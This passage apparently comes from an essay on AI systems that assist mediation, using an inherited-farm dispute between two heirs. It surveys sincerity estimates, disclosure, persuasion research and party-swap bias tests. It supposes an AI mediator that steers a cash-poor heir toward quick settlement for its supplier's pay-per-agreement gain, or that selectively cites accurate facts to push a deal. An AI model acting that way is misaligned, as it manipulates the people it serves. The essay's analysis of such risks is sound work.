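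An accurate method can still put a heavier burden on one party. In the earlier calculation, hearing Ana state her principle raised the mediator's estimate of her sincerity only from 50 percent to about 56, because 80 percent of people in her position might say the same without meaning it. Suppose a cousin with no stake in the farm also says that family land must never be sold. If only 10 percent of people in the cousin's position would say so insincerely, the estimate for the cousin rises to 91 percent. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but people with more to lose have to do more to be believed. If Ben were rich enough not to care about the money, his principle would seem more sincere than Ana's for that reason alone.

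This problem remains even if the mediator asks both heirs the same questions. The mediator can reduce it by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on wealth, such as how each heir behaved in earlier family decisions. It should be careful about treating a financial sacrifice as proof of sincerity, because Ben may be able to afford one that would ruin Ana.

The mediator can also make the opposite mistake and treat Ana's need for a home as a love of the land, which may leave her with a covenant and nowhere to live. The mediator should say early on that having a stake isn't shameful, so that Ana has less reason to disguise hers.

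The safest rule is that the label may affect what the mediator discusses first and how it raises the subject, but never how much anyone receives. If the covenant has a cost, the heirs should settle who bears it by a standard they have both discussed, whatever the AI thinks of their motives.

### Whose values come first

An AI that assists a human mediator has more people to satisfy than Ana and Ben. Garcia Ayala and colleagues list the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the host institution and the client who pays. They argue that whichever of these the AI prioritizes, it will be misaligned with at least one of the others. They reached this conclusion in a design exercise, imagining AI agents for difficult cases from their interviews with 21 mediators. They didn't ask the mediators to rank these people's values, and they haven't built or tested the agents.

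One case involved violence between Central American and Armenian students at a school. The lead mediator brought in a junior colleague who shared the Central American students' language and background. The colleague joked with them in Spanish slang, then began telling them that their actions were wrong. The Armenian students withdrew and the mediation stalled. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined an agent that would warn mediators when they strayed from an agreed plan. It would have flagged the slang as a breach of neutrality. The lead mediator might have welcomed that warning, but his colleague was also using the slang to build trust.

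The mediators wanted different things from AI. Sixteen were interested in an AI co-mediator that could help without taking over. One hoped it would tell people their chances of doing better elsewhere, which she felt she couldn't do herself. Another had seen an AI suggest a settlement figure that became an anchor and held up the talks. An heir whose chances an AI puts at 20 percent may see the estimate as partisan, even if the mediator who wanted it sees it as neutral.

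Pricing can also bias an AI mediator. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that an agent priced per agreement may favour quick closure and the people best placed to decide quickly. In the farm dispute, its supplier would be paid sooner if the agent pressed Ben to settle, because he needs cash and will give way sooner. The Model Standards advise human mediators against fees that depend on the result, and the same advice should apply to an AI's supplier.

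Ana and Ben's own choices should come first, within limits that protect their safety and their freedom to refuse. The host institution can decide which cases to accept, and the human mediator can run the sessions, but neither should be able to instruct the AI to prefer a settlement that one heir doesn't want. If the heirs want different things from the process, the AI has no neutral instruction to follow, and the human mediator should raise the question with both.

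### Disclosing and contesting the label

Before the first session, the heirs should know that they are dealing with an AI, which company supplies it, who is paying, and whether anyone earns more if they settle. The Model Standards require human mediators to disclose ties that could raise doubts about their impartiality. An AI should also give the heirs its full instructions, including any to sort disputes into values and stakes, and the fairness rule it uses to suggest a price.

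The mediator should then privately tell each heir how it understands their part of the dispute. It could remind Ana that she said she would accept a sale if she had an equally good home nearby, explain that it therefore plans to begin with housing, and ask whether it has understood her correctly. Telling her "there is a 78 percent chance that this is about your house" would be accurate but insulting. If she wants the probability, the mediator should give it to her, along with the answers it is based on.

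Ben should not see her label unless she agrees. It comes from her private session, and he could use it against her.

If Ana objects, she should be able to correct the record and add evidence. If she and the AI still disagree, a human mediator can read the same material without knowing the AI's answer. If that doesn't settle it, the mediator should treat the dispute as mixed and discuss both the principle and the house. Some people will use this procedure to pass off a stake as a principle, but they won't gain much because how the dispute is classified doesn't determine the financial outcome.

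But people may not use a right to object. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. Ana might accept a wrong label for the same reason. The mediator should ask her for the strongest objection to its reading and show her what it has changed as a result.

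### Influence without a side

A mediator's influence is a threat to neutrality even when its rules are fair. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

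The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. People also couldn't tell when it was wrong, as their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

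Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about an election a year away, but less so about a deed of sale, because the mediator's influence on Ana only has to last until she signs. If it fades afterwards, she is left with an agreement she no longer believes in. A cooling-off period would help, though nobody knows how long it would need to be.

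*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found much weaker effects when the persuasion was covert. The researchers gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

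A mediator doesn't have that problem, because Ana and Ben have come to talk about the farm and will do so in every session. Their situation is closer to the single long conversation than to eight weeks of occasional remarks, so the small effect of covert persuasion should not reassure them much. But these experiments used AI systems instructed to persuade. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how to divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity, some after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money.

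An instruction to be neutral may not be enough. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that an AI told only to provide facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as an AI that was trying to persuade. This is mostly good in the case of conspiracy theories, because the facts tend to point one way. The choice of facts matters more in the farm dispute. A mediator that keeps mentioning the $60,000 cost of a court sale, but never what Ana would lose by moving, could push her towards a deal even if everything it said was accurate.

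*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests comparing an AI's influence on people's views with the results of deliberative polling, in which people learn about a question and discuss it before giving an opinion. On public policy, this could help separate useful information from manipulation. A family has no such poll, but the mediator can give both heirs the same short list of facts and let each add to it.

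Full disclosure may also help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people read a card that revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before the chat began. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the study, while a simple label did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people, in which a short general warning also gave some protection. But in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Perhaps the exact instructions matter, or people find it harder to dismiss good evidence about a conspiracy theory than an argument about policy. In any case, an AI mediator should disclose its instructions and keep its messages short.

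### Swapping the parties

Fisher and colleagues express uniform neutrality as *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), meaning that a model *M* should give roughly the same answer to a question *x* whether it has information *K* or *L* about the person asking. An evaluator can test this by swapping the parties' identities. The earlier tests did this for the diagnosis, but a mediator can give both heirs the same label and still treat them differently.

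An evaluator could run the farm case 200 times, calling the heir who lives on the farm Ana in half the runs and Ben in the other half, with every other detail the same. If the AI suggests a sale in 60 of the Ana runs and 45 of the Ben runs, the name seems to matter, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100. The evaluator should also compare how long the AI's messages to each heir are, how often it asks each to give something up, and whose words it uses in the draft.

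The swap has to separate the person from the argument. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses simulated debates on 62 political propositions. In one version, the side a user argues for doesn't depend on the user's political outlook. If it did, a model that gave way more often to conservatives might only be responding to the arguments conservatives tend to make. For the farm, the evaluator could keep Ana's message word for word and change only whether she is rich or poor, religious or not, and a man or a woman.

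The evaluator should also vary the legal default, because swapping names won't reveal a bias towards one of the principles, such as always recommending a sale. In some runs the law would let either heir force a sale, and in others it would let either heir block it. If the AI recommends a sale under both laws, even when the heirs' principles and finances give no reason to prefer one, the bias probably comes from the model.

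In real mediations, the supplier could ask each party privately, before and after a session, how strongly they hold their principle. If the answers of people with views like Ana's keep changing and those of people with views like Ben's don't, the AI may be biased, or one side may have heard better reasons. An independent reviewer could then read a sample of the sessions, with the parties' consent, to check what the AI told each side.
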